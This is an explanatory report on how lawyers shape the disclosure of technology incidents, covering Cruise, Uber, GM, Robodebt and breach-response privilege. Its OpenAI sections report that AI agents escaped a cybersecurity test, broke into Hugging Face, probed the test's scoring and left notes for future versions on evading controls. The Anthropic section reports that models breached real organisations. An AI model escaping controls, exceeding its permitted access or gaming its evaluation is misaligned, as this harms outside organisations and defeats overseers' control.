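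A second report was due after ten days. Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether anything had changed. He asked three colleagues for updates on the incident, and in particular on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, meaning only on her condition. The paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident and reported that there was nothing new. There is no evidence that a lawyer read the second report before the paralegal filed it.

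Bleich first looked at the reports when the third was due, at the urging of GM, which was outside Cruise's decision group. He told staff to make the third report "complete and accurate". Rubenstein thought it did not need to mention the dragging because a forthcoming recall notice would. Bleich insisted on including it, with further encouragement from GM, and Cruise finally disclosed in the report it filed on 3 November that the car had pulled the woman forward.

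The Cruise record also suggests that the delays had different causes. Late detection accounts for about six hours, from the crash to Wood's message. Correcting the written reports took a month, mostly because of a misreading of the rule and poor supervision. Legal caution may have contributed to a shorter delay in October. The DMV asked for a longer video on October 10, and Cruise staff raised legal concerns while discussing what to send and when. Cruise uploaded the 45-second version on October 13, after the DMV had rejected a different one.

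### Intent, penalties and what became of Cruise

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It noted that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the day after the crash and played it for city officials. However, some employees had heard that a colleague at the DMV meeting was relieved that the officials had missed the dragging.

In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Federal prosecutors in San Francisco announced the admission in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the written report, whereas Cruise's summary of the law firm's findings had limited the conclusion about intent to the spoken briefings of 3 October. The admission and the law firm's conclusion therefore conflict less than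 they seem to.

The admission was also part of a deal in which prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise paid a fine, cooperated and set up a safety compliance programme. A company can accept such terms to avoid a trial, and the announcement does not identify which employee intended to obstruct anything, so it would be unfair to treat the admission as a finding against a particular lawyer.

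The fine was $500,000. NHTSA imposed a further $1.5 million, and Claims Journal (2024) reports that the Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. These penalties total about $2.1 million. News reports put Cruise's separate settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million.

Losing the permit cost Cruise much more. But the DMV suspended it over both the omission and the car's behavior, so Cruise might have lost it even if Fenrick had explained the dragging at the first opportunity. Nine employees left in December 2023, including Bleich, according to Axios' *GM's Cruise fires key leaders amid robotaxi investigations* (2023). A year later, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It is impossible to know how much the omission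 contributed to that decision.

The Cruise case also shows that a company can benefit from disclosing its lawyers' conduct. Cruise published the Quinn Emanuel report even though every page is marked "Privileged and Confidential". It also gave prosecutors some privileged documents under a limited waiver, and the prosecutors counted this in Cruise's favour.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Much less is publicly known about what OpenAI's lawyers did in July 2026, when agents in one of the company's cybersecurity tests escaped and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It disclosed this before the end of July.

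Hugging Face therefore announced the breach four days before OpenAI had worked out who was responsible. If OpenAI's dates are right, its lawyers cannot have delayed a warning to Hugging Face during that week, because OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to warn about. The delay came from monitoring that did not catch the agents. A general counsel could still have influenced the monitoring months earlier, for instance by asking before the test who would watch the agents and whom to call if one got out.

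Once OpenAI knew about the incident, it had to contain the agents, tell Hugging Face and the public, decide whether to let outsiders investigate, and keep the evidence. On 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general formally demanded that the company preserve every record of the incident, specifically including any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" on how to escape OpenAI's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

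An engineer on any incident team might want to delete those notes immediately, in case another agent reads them or they end up in the next model's training data. A lawyer has to stop the engineer because the notes are evidence. They can satisfy both concerns by moving a copy to storage that no agent can reach and recording who moved it, but they have to talk before the engineer starts cleaning up. Fifteen days passed between 20 July and the states' letter. OpenAI could surely have foreseen a lawsuit by then, so a careful lawyer would not have waited for the letter.

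On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and the research organisation Redwood published reports on the attack. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. It investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, whereas Quinn Emanuel had read people's messages and asked what they knew before each meeting. An explanation of why an agent attacked Hugging Face does not establish which executive approved the test, whether someone had objected, or when the general counsel heard about it.

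### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is seeking answers to some of those questions. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued the company on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices.

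Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before they attacked Hugging Face, although it had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight. He also says the attack was one of "80 known incidents". These are allegations, and it is hard to say how alarming the number 80 is without knowing what Bonta counts as an incident.

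OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It said the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. Pointing to other laboratories does not answer the allegation about missed signs, though it may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue.

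If OpenAI's staff missed those signs, the company had a detection problem, and legal advice could have helped only by improving the monitoring. If somebody saw the signs and let the test continue, they made that decision knowing the risk, and a court could ask whether it was reckless. The date of discovery would also be earlier than the 20 July date in OpenAI's account. If an engineer had noticed an escape on 9 July, for example, the company would have had time to prevent the attack.

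The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions" about its incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Lawyers often advise a company under investigation to answer slowly and narrowly, but OpenAI may also lack some of the answers or think it has given them. The missing answers alone are therefore not evidence that lawyers held them back.

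OpenAI was fairly candid in public before the lawsuit. It called the attack a "warning shot" and said that "without proper safeguards" capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions. A cautious lawyer might have deleted the words about safeguards, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI lacked them. He already uses the company's past warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that it understood the danger. If executives conclude that candour only helps the people suing them, they may say less after the next attack, and other developers would lose a useful warning.

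### The Medicare portal and other breaches

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that there had been access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI itself found out late.

The gap began when OpenAI detected the access, so late detection cannot explain it, but lawyers did not necessarily cause it. Staff may have needed time to confirm what the agent had reached, or to find the right official in Canberra. They may have told a lawyer at once and waited two weeks for an answer, or not told one until 9 September. Each cause would call for a different remedy. For example, hiring more lawyers would help if the legal department was overloaded, but not if the engineers had not told it about the access.

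Jason Kwon, OpenAI's former general counsel, testified at a hearing in October. An executive can usually say, without revealing legal advice, when the company learned of an incident and when it told the victim. So legal privilege is a poor reason for leaving the dates in the table below blank, although it may well explain the last column.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July 2026, saying that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The announcement came three to four months after the earliest test. It also came shortly after OpenAI's, which may have led Anthropic to search its old records. If so, most of the delay was due to late detection, but the dates alone are not enough to establish this.

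The table also has a row for Google's test breach. "Unknown" marks a cell for which there is no reliable public source.

| Incident | Date of event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure | Known role of lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July, by OpenAI's account; California alleges earlier signs | Date unknown; Hugging Face had disclosed the breach before OpenAI traced it | 16 July by Hugging Face; later in July by OpenAI | Unknown |
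| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Unknown | August 2026 | 10 September 2026, to the Australian government | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July 2026 | Unknown |
| Google's test breach | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The dates on which victims were told are particularly important. An organisation that learns of a break-in on the second day can change its passwords and check what the intruder copied, but if it learns on the fortieth, it may have been exposed all that time. Public disclosure is a poor substitute for private notice, because a company can warn a victim within hours, before it understands the incident well enough to explain it publicly. The statutory deadlines are mostly for reports to governments, so a lawyer who checks only those could meet them all and still leave the victim uninformed.

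Lawyers were probably involved in these decisions even though the last column doesn't show it, since incidents like these raise questions about liability and notification. The column also doesn't show what they advised. A general counsel could have insisted on telling the Australian government or spent a month advising against it.

### Who may talk to the investigators

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over an alleged "breach of trust". Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, where Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

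In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny leaking information to the press about supposed new AI architectures that would be harder to monitor. They also do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

Korbak says he made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies during an unprecedented investigation, while those policies were "being developed in real time". Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' written reasoning readable by humans. He says he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

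In a case unrelated to outside investigators, OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She then accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes.

Neither account is independent. The researchers have reputations to protect, and OpenAI has a decision to defend and perhaps employees' privacy to respect. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have followed the rules as he understood them while his managers thought he had broken them. That is quite likely to happen if people are writing the rules during the investigation. The company's records might settle this if, for example, they contain a written instruction about METR and the date he received it.

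The dismissals also raise the question of who should make such rules. The legal department is the natural choice because it drafts confidentiality agreements and knows that showing a privileged document to an outsider can destroy the privilege. But it may also be defending the company against the states, which could benefit from anything the investigators learn. This gives its lawyers good reason to share less, in addition to the usual reasons for restricting written reports after an incident.

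Suppose an investigator asks the invented company's research contact for a complete log at ten o'clock on a Friday night. The contact thinks she needs it to understand the attack. The lawyer worries that it contains customers' data and an engineer's guess about whose fault the attack was. If the company has no rule, the contact can send the log and risk his job, or refuse and slow the investigation. The company could write a page of rules in advance covering what he may send without asking, who decides about the rest, and how soon that person has to reply. The lawyer could remove the customers' data that night. The engineer's guess is harder to judge, and the board committee may be better placed to decide on it than a lawyer preparing the company's defence.

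The company's power over the finished report matters as much as access. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR said it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR added that this was not true of the other reports on its website. Readers therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had cut anything from the GPT-5 report.

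Some redactions are sensible, such as removing a working method for breaking into Hugging Face. But a company with a right of approval can also remove a sentence because it is embarrassing, and readers of the published text can't tell the two kinds of cut apart. Investigators could mark each cut, give the general reason for it, and say whether they agreed with it and whether it affected their conclusions. A lawyer who wanted the report to be believed would have reason to accept those terms.

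The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or give auditors much narrower access. OpenAI has not ended that work, and METR is among the organisations it is now admitting for embedded assessments. Whether METR learns as much as before will depend partly on whether the employees it meets think they could be fired for answering honestly.

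## Lawyers in charge of cyber incident response: interviews and court rulings

When an American company finds hackers in its network, it often calls a lawyer from an outside firm first. The lawyer hires the technical investigators, joins their calls and often decides whether they write a report. These lawyers, known in the industry as "breach coaches", have far more control over an incident than Cruise's lawyers seem to have had.

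For *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) interviewed 69 people about cyber incident response: 28 lawyers, 20 incident response specialists, 16 people from the insurance business and 5 others, including regulators. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) use the same interviews in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* to examine the legal reasons for the lawyers' practices.

The sample covers a good part of the insured market, since it includes staff from 70 per cent of the law firms that worked with more than two of the insurers studied. But the team did not count how many people declined to take part, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing to talk. The team also left out companies' own general counsel, because they rarely specialise in breaches, so the interviews are about outside lawyers, who move on to other clients after an incident.

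### How the lawyer comes to be in charge

Lawyers usually come to lead the response through the company's cyber insurance, which at least four million American firms had in 2020. A policyholder that discovers a breach calls the insurer's hotline, and a law firm typically answers. The law firm recommends investigators from a list approved by the insurer, which has already negotiated their fees, often at a discount of about 30 per cent. The law firm then often hires the investigators on the company's behalf.

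A few law firms get most of this work. One appeared on the lists of about 80 per cent of the 24 insurers studied. An investigator who annoys such a firm can lose many future cases, whereas the company with the breach may never need an investigator again. One investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that "the breach coach is the most important client". Some investigation firms keep spreadsheets of how particular lawyers like findings presented.

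Companies without insurance get similar advice. Mondaq's *Cyber Incident Response*, written by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends that companies consider hiring outside lawyers and a forensic investigator within hours of identifying a significant incident. It suggests an agreement among the company, the lawyer and the investigator to help keep the investigation privileged.

### Three reports that courts ordered companies to hand over

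Privilege can cover an investigator's communications if the lawyer needs the investigator's help to give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a lawyer or consultant prepares because a lawsuit is expected. Neither covers ordinary business work. Finding out how hackers got in is useful to a business whether or not anybody sues, so courts have to decide what the investigation was for.

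Capital One, an American bank, lost the personal data of 100 million customers in 2019. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the day after discovering the breach, and the bank and the firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the firm's direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers first, but in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers suing it. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank, which had first paid it from a "business critical" budget, and dozens of technical employees had received the report. The court concluded that Capital One would have wanted essentially the same report without a lawsuit.

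Hackers stole a client's confidential information from the law firm Clark Hill. When the client sued, the firm said that it had run two investigations, one for business purposes and one for its lawyers, and that the lawyers' investigation was protected. In 2021, a federal court in Washington, D.C., found little evidence that the business investigation had produced anything separate. Clark Hill had shared the lawyers' report with its IT staff and the FBI, and the report recommended ways to improve security. The court decided that the firm had mainly wanted cybersecurity expertise and had "papered" the arrangement using its attorneys.

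The third case involved Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores in Pennsylvania. Its lawyers hired an investigator after signs that someone had stolen payment card data. The contract described the job as finding out whether a breach had happened, which suggested to the court that nobody yet expected a lawsuit. The investigator also worked alongside the IT staff and sent its report straight to Rutter's, which paid it directly. In July 2021, the court ordered Rutter's to disclose the report.

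Other companies kept their reports confidential in fairly similar circumstances. Experian, a credit reporting company, had also used Mandiant before its breach, but a court in California treated the earlier work as separate. A court in Maryland protected a report for the hotel company Marriott even though it contained security recommendations. A lawyer advising on the day of a breach therefore cannot know whether a court will protect the report.

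Under all of these rulings, the more a company used its report to repair its systems, the harder it became to argue that the report was legal work. Lawyers who wanted to protect the next report therefore had reason to make it less useful, as the table shows.

| What counted against the company | What some lawyers now do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| It already employed the investigator (Capital One) | Hire a new investigator after the breach | The newcomer has to learn the network during the emergency |
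| Technical staff received the report (Capital One, Clark Hill) | Restrict findings to a small group | The people making repairs may not see them |
| The report gave security advice (Clark Hill) | Give the advice aloud or in another document | Advice is harder to track and easier to forget |
| The investigator worked directly with IT staff (Rutter's) | Join calls and require copies of emails | Delay, during which short-lived evidence can disappear |
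| The company paid from a business budget or directly (Capital One, Rutter's) | Pay from the legal budget or through the law firm | Mostly paperwork |

Some lawyers followed these practices before 2020, so the practices did not begin with the rulings. But several told the researchers that the Capital One decision had made them stricter.

### The report that nobody writes

Lawyers can avoid uncertainty over whether a court will order the disclosure of a report by not having one written. All 23 lawyers in the second round of interviews said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. One lawyer estimated from memory that about 75 per cent of cases had a written report before the Capital One ruling and no more than 25 per cent after it. Investigators also said that reports had become rarer.

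When investigators do write a report, the lawyer usually edits it. One lawyer's instructions were "no adjectives, no adverbs". An investigator described arguing for two or three days about whether a report could say that a server was vulnerable. Deleting an insult from a report is harmless, but the person responsible for a server needs to know that it is vulnerable.

Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good. The incidents with the most to learn from are therefore probably the least documented, and anyone who studied only the existing reports would overestimate how good corporate security is.

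Recommendations often reach the company in a conversation or a slide presentation. Most lawyers thought companies were as likely to follow this advice as written advice, though a sizeable minority disagreed. Investigators pointed out that IT managers use written findings to argue for funding, and that when staff leave, the company loses what they were told. One asked how he was supposed to read out 7,000 internet addresses that a company needed to block or allow.

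People outside the company learn even less. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5 per cent of claims. Most lawyers feared that sharing a document with an insurer, auditor or regulator would forfeit its protection, so they preferred to answer specific questions by phone. A regulator interviewed by Woods and colleagues asked only "half-heartedly" whether a report existed, because usually nobody had written one.

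Whether this caution serves the client depends on how likely a lawsuit is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a written report would reduce the chance of a second breach from 20 to 15 per cent, and that a second breach would cost $4 million. The report would save the company $200,000 on average (0.05 × $4 million). Suppose also that a lawsuit has a 2 per cent chance of getting far enough for the other side to demand the report, which would then add $3 million to the settlement. The report would cost the company $60,000 on average in settlements (0.02 × $3 million), less than it saves, so the company should have it written.

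If the chance of such a lawsuit were 10 per cent, the cost would be $300,000 and the lawyer would be right to advise against it. Schwarcz and colleagues cite studies finding that most cyber incidents never lead to litigation, and that few lawsuits reach the stage where the parties exchange documents. They suspect that breach lawyers overrate the danger, partly because worrying about it keeps lawyers in charge. The interviews cannot establish that motive, and lawyers may overrate the danger because they remember a case lost over a report better than the many reports that nobody requested.

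### What lawyers say in their own defence

Breach lawyers have a reasonable case, because early theories about an incident are often wrong and an email containing one can look like a confession. In one incident, hackers had compromised the IT director's computer, and the chief executive immediately decided this was how they had got in. Timestamps later showed that the breach had begun earlier. The lawyer who described this incident also recalled a preliminary report accusing a client of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", a judgement the investigators had not been hired to make.

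Some security recommendations are also poor. Lawyers complained of standard lists that had little to do with the incident. They also complained that investigators used their findings to sell more services, and a lawyer who removes such a sales pitch from a report helps the client.

Lawyers also help coordinate the response. After a breach, a company may have to notify customers, regulators and business partners under different rules while dealing with its insurer and the police. A small business with no plan gets a team that has worked together many times, on terms agreed before the emergency. One participant in the researchers' online workshop called this a "HUGE benefit". *Lessons Lost* accepts that these services have value and does not try to calculate whether lawyers do more good than harm overall.

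The candour argument for legal privilege is that people will be more honest about their mistakes if a plaintiff cannot read what they say. One version, published on JD Supra, is that a company could reasonably fear that an audit meant to protect consumers would become evidence against it. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) warn that growing litigation and regulation are straining privilege and exposing victims of cyberattacks to more risk. Their main example is the SEC's attempt to get information from Covington & Burling, a law firm that had been hacked.

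The interviews support only part of this argument. Investigators spoke more freely on calls than in writing, but they had learned never to criticise a client's security, "especially in writing". The lawyers do not trust courts to uphold privilege, so they ask people to behave as though courts will reject it. The company therefore keeps information secret without gaining much of the candour that is supposed to justify the secrecy.

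### Protecting the investigation and publishing the facts

A breach report now both helps the company repair its systems and provides evidence of whether the company was careless. Schwarcz and colleagues propose separating these two functions.

For the first job, they would create a new privilege for cyber incident response. It would begin with the breach, so a company would not need a lawyer to obtain it, and it would cover discussions among the company's technical staff. The company could show its findings to an insurer, auditor or regulator without losing the protection. The proposal would also restrict the use in court of improvements made after the breach. An engineer could then write "the server was vulnerable, and here is how to fix it" without first asking a lawyer.

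The proposal would also require the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis in a standard form that both regulators and people suing the company could use. This requirement is essential because the new privilege alone would make it easier to hide negligence.

The Sedona Conference (2019), a legal research group, had earlier proposed a privilege that would also cover security work done before any breach, though a court could override it if the other side had a substantial need for the material. Schwarcz and colleagues object that their interviewees saw little sign of legal fears holding back that work. Protecting it would deprive courts of evidence about whether the company had taken reasonable precautions.

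The proposal depends heavily on what companies must disclose. If the list of required facts is short, they could comply while concealing the cause of the breach, but lawyers will want to supervise every line of a long disclosure, as they do now. *Lessons Lost* also suggests that governments could pay for investigations, as the United States does for transport accidents, or that insurers could ask for written reports on small incidents that are unlikely to reach court. Insurers could do this without new legislation.

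### OpenAI's deleted datasets

A dispute over OpenAI's training data shows how legal privilege can hide a lawyer's part in a decision from outsiders. In 2022, OpenAI deleted two datasets of books that came from Library Genesis, a website that distributes pirated copies. Authors later sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted to know why it had deleted the datasets. OpenAI first said it was no longer using them, then argued that its reasons were privileged.

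In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion, on the grounds that a company could not give a reason and then claim it was secret. A district judge has since set that order aside, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says*.

Messages from non-lawyers have been easier to obtain. The authors' filing, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Training Admission* (2026), attributes a June 2022 message to OpenAI's vice president of research at the time: "now is the right time to excise Libgen from our systems and storage". The vice president apparently gave the company's growing presence in the news as the reason. The authors chose the quotation to help their case, and it does not show what the lawyers advised. The lawyers may have recommended the deletion, warned that it could look like destroying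 evidence, or asked for a record of what the datasets contained.

The wider case is still open. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that in September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. His ruling may settle whether OpenAI owes the authors anything without explaining why the company deleted the books.

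### Uber's embedded lawyer

Uber had a lawyer, Craig Clark, on its security team when hackers attacked the company in 2016, but his presence did not prevent a crime. Clark reported to Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, who was also a lawyer and a former federal prosecutor.

That November, two hackers emailed Sullivan to say they had found a weakness in Uber's systems and copied its data. They had taken information about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driving licence numbers. Ten days before the email, Sullivan had testified under oath about Uber's security to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law and was investigating an earlier breach at the company.

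Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who report a flaw without exploiting it. In return, the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data. Clark helped draft the agreements and later testified at Sullivan's trial with immunity from prosecution. The court heard that Clark had advised that Uber might not have to disclose the incident if it could treat the hackers as part of the bounty programme and be confident that they had deleted the data.

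Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, knew about the payment, but Uber's general counsel and the lawyers answering the FTC's questions did not. They kept dealing with the agency about the company's security without knowing that Uber had just suffered a larger breach. Uber disclosed the incident in November 2017 under a new chief executive, who dismissed Sullivan and Clark.

A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Sullivan appealed, arguing among other things that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected this argument and upheld the convictions in March 2025.

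Clark had most of what an embedded adviser is supposed to need. He joined early, knew the facts and understood the disclosure laws. But he worked for the executive whose conduct most needed checking, and his advice seems to have shown the team how a breach might be made to fit an exception. A lawyer in that position can easily shift from asking whether a breach must be reported to asking what facts would exempt it. That shift is dangerous when the people in the room can simply state in a document that those facts are true.

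It might have helped to require any lawyer who learns of a breach to tell the general counsel the same day. The general counsel could then have told the lawyers dealing with the FTC. She might still have agreed to conceal the breach, but Sullivan would have had to persuade someone who did not report to him. Like the cases at OpenAI and Meta, this one became public because something went wrong, so we can't tell from it how common such failures are.

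### From data breaches to AI incidents

The incentive to avoid written findings is probably stronger in AI incidents. Breached companies are usually victims of somebody else's crime, whereas a developer whose agent breaks into a hospital's network has caused the harm itself. It should expect lawsuits, as OpenAI's experience since July suggests. In the invented calculation above, raising the chance of a damaging lawsuit from 2 to 10 per cent was enough to make the report not worth writing for the company. But other developers could use the report's findings to prevent similar incidents with their own agents, and the company's lawyer has no duty to consider that benefit.

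Other findings from the interviews apply less well to large AI developers. Such a developer is unlikely to depend on an insurer's hotline, and its own researchers may understand the model better than any investigator a law firm could hire. It may also be less free to leave things unwritten, because the new AI laws require reports of some incidents. OpenAI and two outside organisations published accounts of the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks, far more openness than most interviewees described.

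AI companies also face a newer privilege problem, because an engineer trying to understand thousands of pages of an agent's logs will probably ask a language model to summarise them, and the summaries may not be privileged. A federal judge in New York held in February 2026 that about 31 documents a criminal defendant had made with Claude were not privileged, according to Mondaq's *Public AI Use Not Privileged*. The defendant had used a public version of the tool without his lawyers' direction, and its privacy policy allowed the provider to disclose what he typed. A developer using a private model at its lawyer's request would have a better argument for privilege, but the lawyer should arrange this before the engineer starts.

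Nobody knows whether lawyer-led response leads to more breaches later. The interviewees had professional reputations to defend, and Woods and colleagues did not trust them to isolate the effect, so the researchers presented the interviewees' views on it as opinions. Comparing companies that received written reports with those that did not would be misleading because lawyers avoid reports when security is bad. The companies without reports would probably suffer more breaches even if the reports were worthless. An insurer could test the effect of reports by choosing at random which of its small, low-risk claims require one, then comparing how many companies in each group report another breach.

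## Official inquiries into technology failures where lawyers were involved

Legal privilege usually keeps a lawyer's part in a decision secret, but official investigators sometimes get to read the legal files, as they did after three technology failures. When General Motors had a faulty ignition switch investigated, it gave the investigator full access. A Royal Commission obtained Australian departments' legal advice on Robodebt, a scheme that calculated false debts. Britain's Post Office waived privilege for a public inquiry into Horizon, the accounting software that led it to prosecute innocent people.

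In each case, some lawyers knew of a serious problem well before the organisation dealt with it, but their knowledge did not change the decision. Some lawyers who could have acted were not told. Others warned colleagues, who ignored them. Still others helped the organisation persist by defending its conduct or suppressing evidence.

Including a lawyer in the decision group could help if she would otherwise not be told about problems. It helps less if colleagues ignore her advice, and it could make matters worse if she uses her position to find reasons to carry on.

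### General Motors: one lawsuit at a time

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM models, a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "Run" position. This shut off the engine and cut power to the airbags, so they would not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 2.59 million. The fund it set up for victims later accepted 124 claims for deaths.

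GM's board asked Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken a decade. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate subcommittee that GM's engineers had always known the cars could stall but did not consider this a safety problem. Those who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags. In 2006, the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number, so later investigators could not understand why newer cars had a different accident record.

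After a crash in Wisconsin killed two young women in October 2006, a police officer correctly concluded, before GM did, that the key had moved and disabled the airbags. His report went to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, and then to GM, Senator Tammy Baldwin said at the hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015).

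GM's in-house lawyers saw the crashes as separate lawsuits. Committees of lawyers decided how much to offer each family, and only settlements above $5 million needed the approval of the general counsel, Michael Millikin. This rule took no account of how dangerous a defect was. GM could have paid ten settlements of $2 million each for the same defect without one of them reaching Millikin. American courts also tend to award less for the death of an older person, as Senator Claire McCaskill noted at the hearing, so settlements for a defect that killed older people could have stayed below the limit for years.

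In 2011, some of GM's lawyers raised the pattern with its engineers, who opened an investigation. Outside lawyers also warned that GM might have to pay punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, for leaving the problem alone for so long. But Valukas found no sense of urgency, and the investigation languished. In 2013, an expert working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt, took the switches apart and found that GM had changed them. Claims Journal's *GM Settles Faulty Ignition Switch Death Suit That Spurred Millions of Recalls* (2015) reports that GM settled with her parents for $5 million. That amount did not require Millikin's approval. GM recalled the cars ten months after the expert's discovery.

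Millikin testified that he first heard of the defect in the first week of February 2014. According to Claims Journal (2014), William Kemp, a senior lawyer who had known of the problem for years, did not tell him until that month. If so, nobody had until then told the one lawyer with the authority to take the matter directly to the chief executive. GM's staff heard the outside lawyers' warning but did little about it. The lawyers who kept settling cases helped this inaction continue, even if none of them intended to hide the defect, because every settlement ended a lawsuit that might have exposed it.

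*ACC Docket*, a magazine for in-house lawyers, partly defended them, pointing out that in-house lawyers in the United States do not personally review every document in every claim and must be seen to support the company's goals to be effective. The first point is fair to an individual lawyer. But GM could have asked somebody to count the crashes in which the airbags failed, which would not have required reading every document. As at Cruise, many people had the important facts and nobody was responsible for putting them together.

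Fear of lawyers may also have made the facts harder to find. Some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to a passage of Valukas's report quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. That belief could have discouraged note-taking even if no lawyer had told them not to take notes.

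### What GM changed

GM dismissed 15 employees, including the senior lawyer responsible for product liability cases. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) notes that Valukas cleared Millikin and the chief executive and found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed this. It wrote to Valukas that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and left out documents showing that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. Jenner & Block had also worked for GM before, so it had a relationship to protect. In September 2015, GM admitted to federal prosecutors that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and had misled customers, and it paid $900 million to defer a prosecution. Prosecutors charged no individual employee. The admission makes it harder to attribute GM's failure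 to disclose the defect to confusion alone, though it does not prove that a lawyer planned the concealment.

Millikin told the senators that he would now personally review every case involving a death or serious injury for unresolved engineering problems before GM settled it or went to trial. He had also made a senior lawyer the chief legal adviser to the head of vehicle safety. That lawyer reports to the general counsel and, less formally, to the head of product development.

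These changes address the failure to tell the general counsel. The new review applies however little money is at stake, and the safety lawyer is an embedded adviser who can hear about a defect before anyone sues. The changes would be less useful if a general counsel heard about a defect and did nothing. McCaskill asked how Millikin had kept his job after such a failure in his department, and Millikin retired the following year. No published study seems to have isolated the lawyers' effect by comparing GM's recalls before and after the changes.

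### Robodebt: advice that vanished between drafts

Australian law bases unemployment benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt relied heavily on "income averaging", in which the government spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system would assume she had earned that average while on benefits and would demand money back, even though she had reported her earnings correctly. SBS reports that the scheme began in 2015 and recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people. The Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes concluded in July 2023 that the government's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

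The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and proposed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation behind it. In late 2014, Social Services asked its own lawyers for advice, and they told it that averaging did not comply with the legislation. Holmes found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice to Human Services at the time, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

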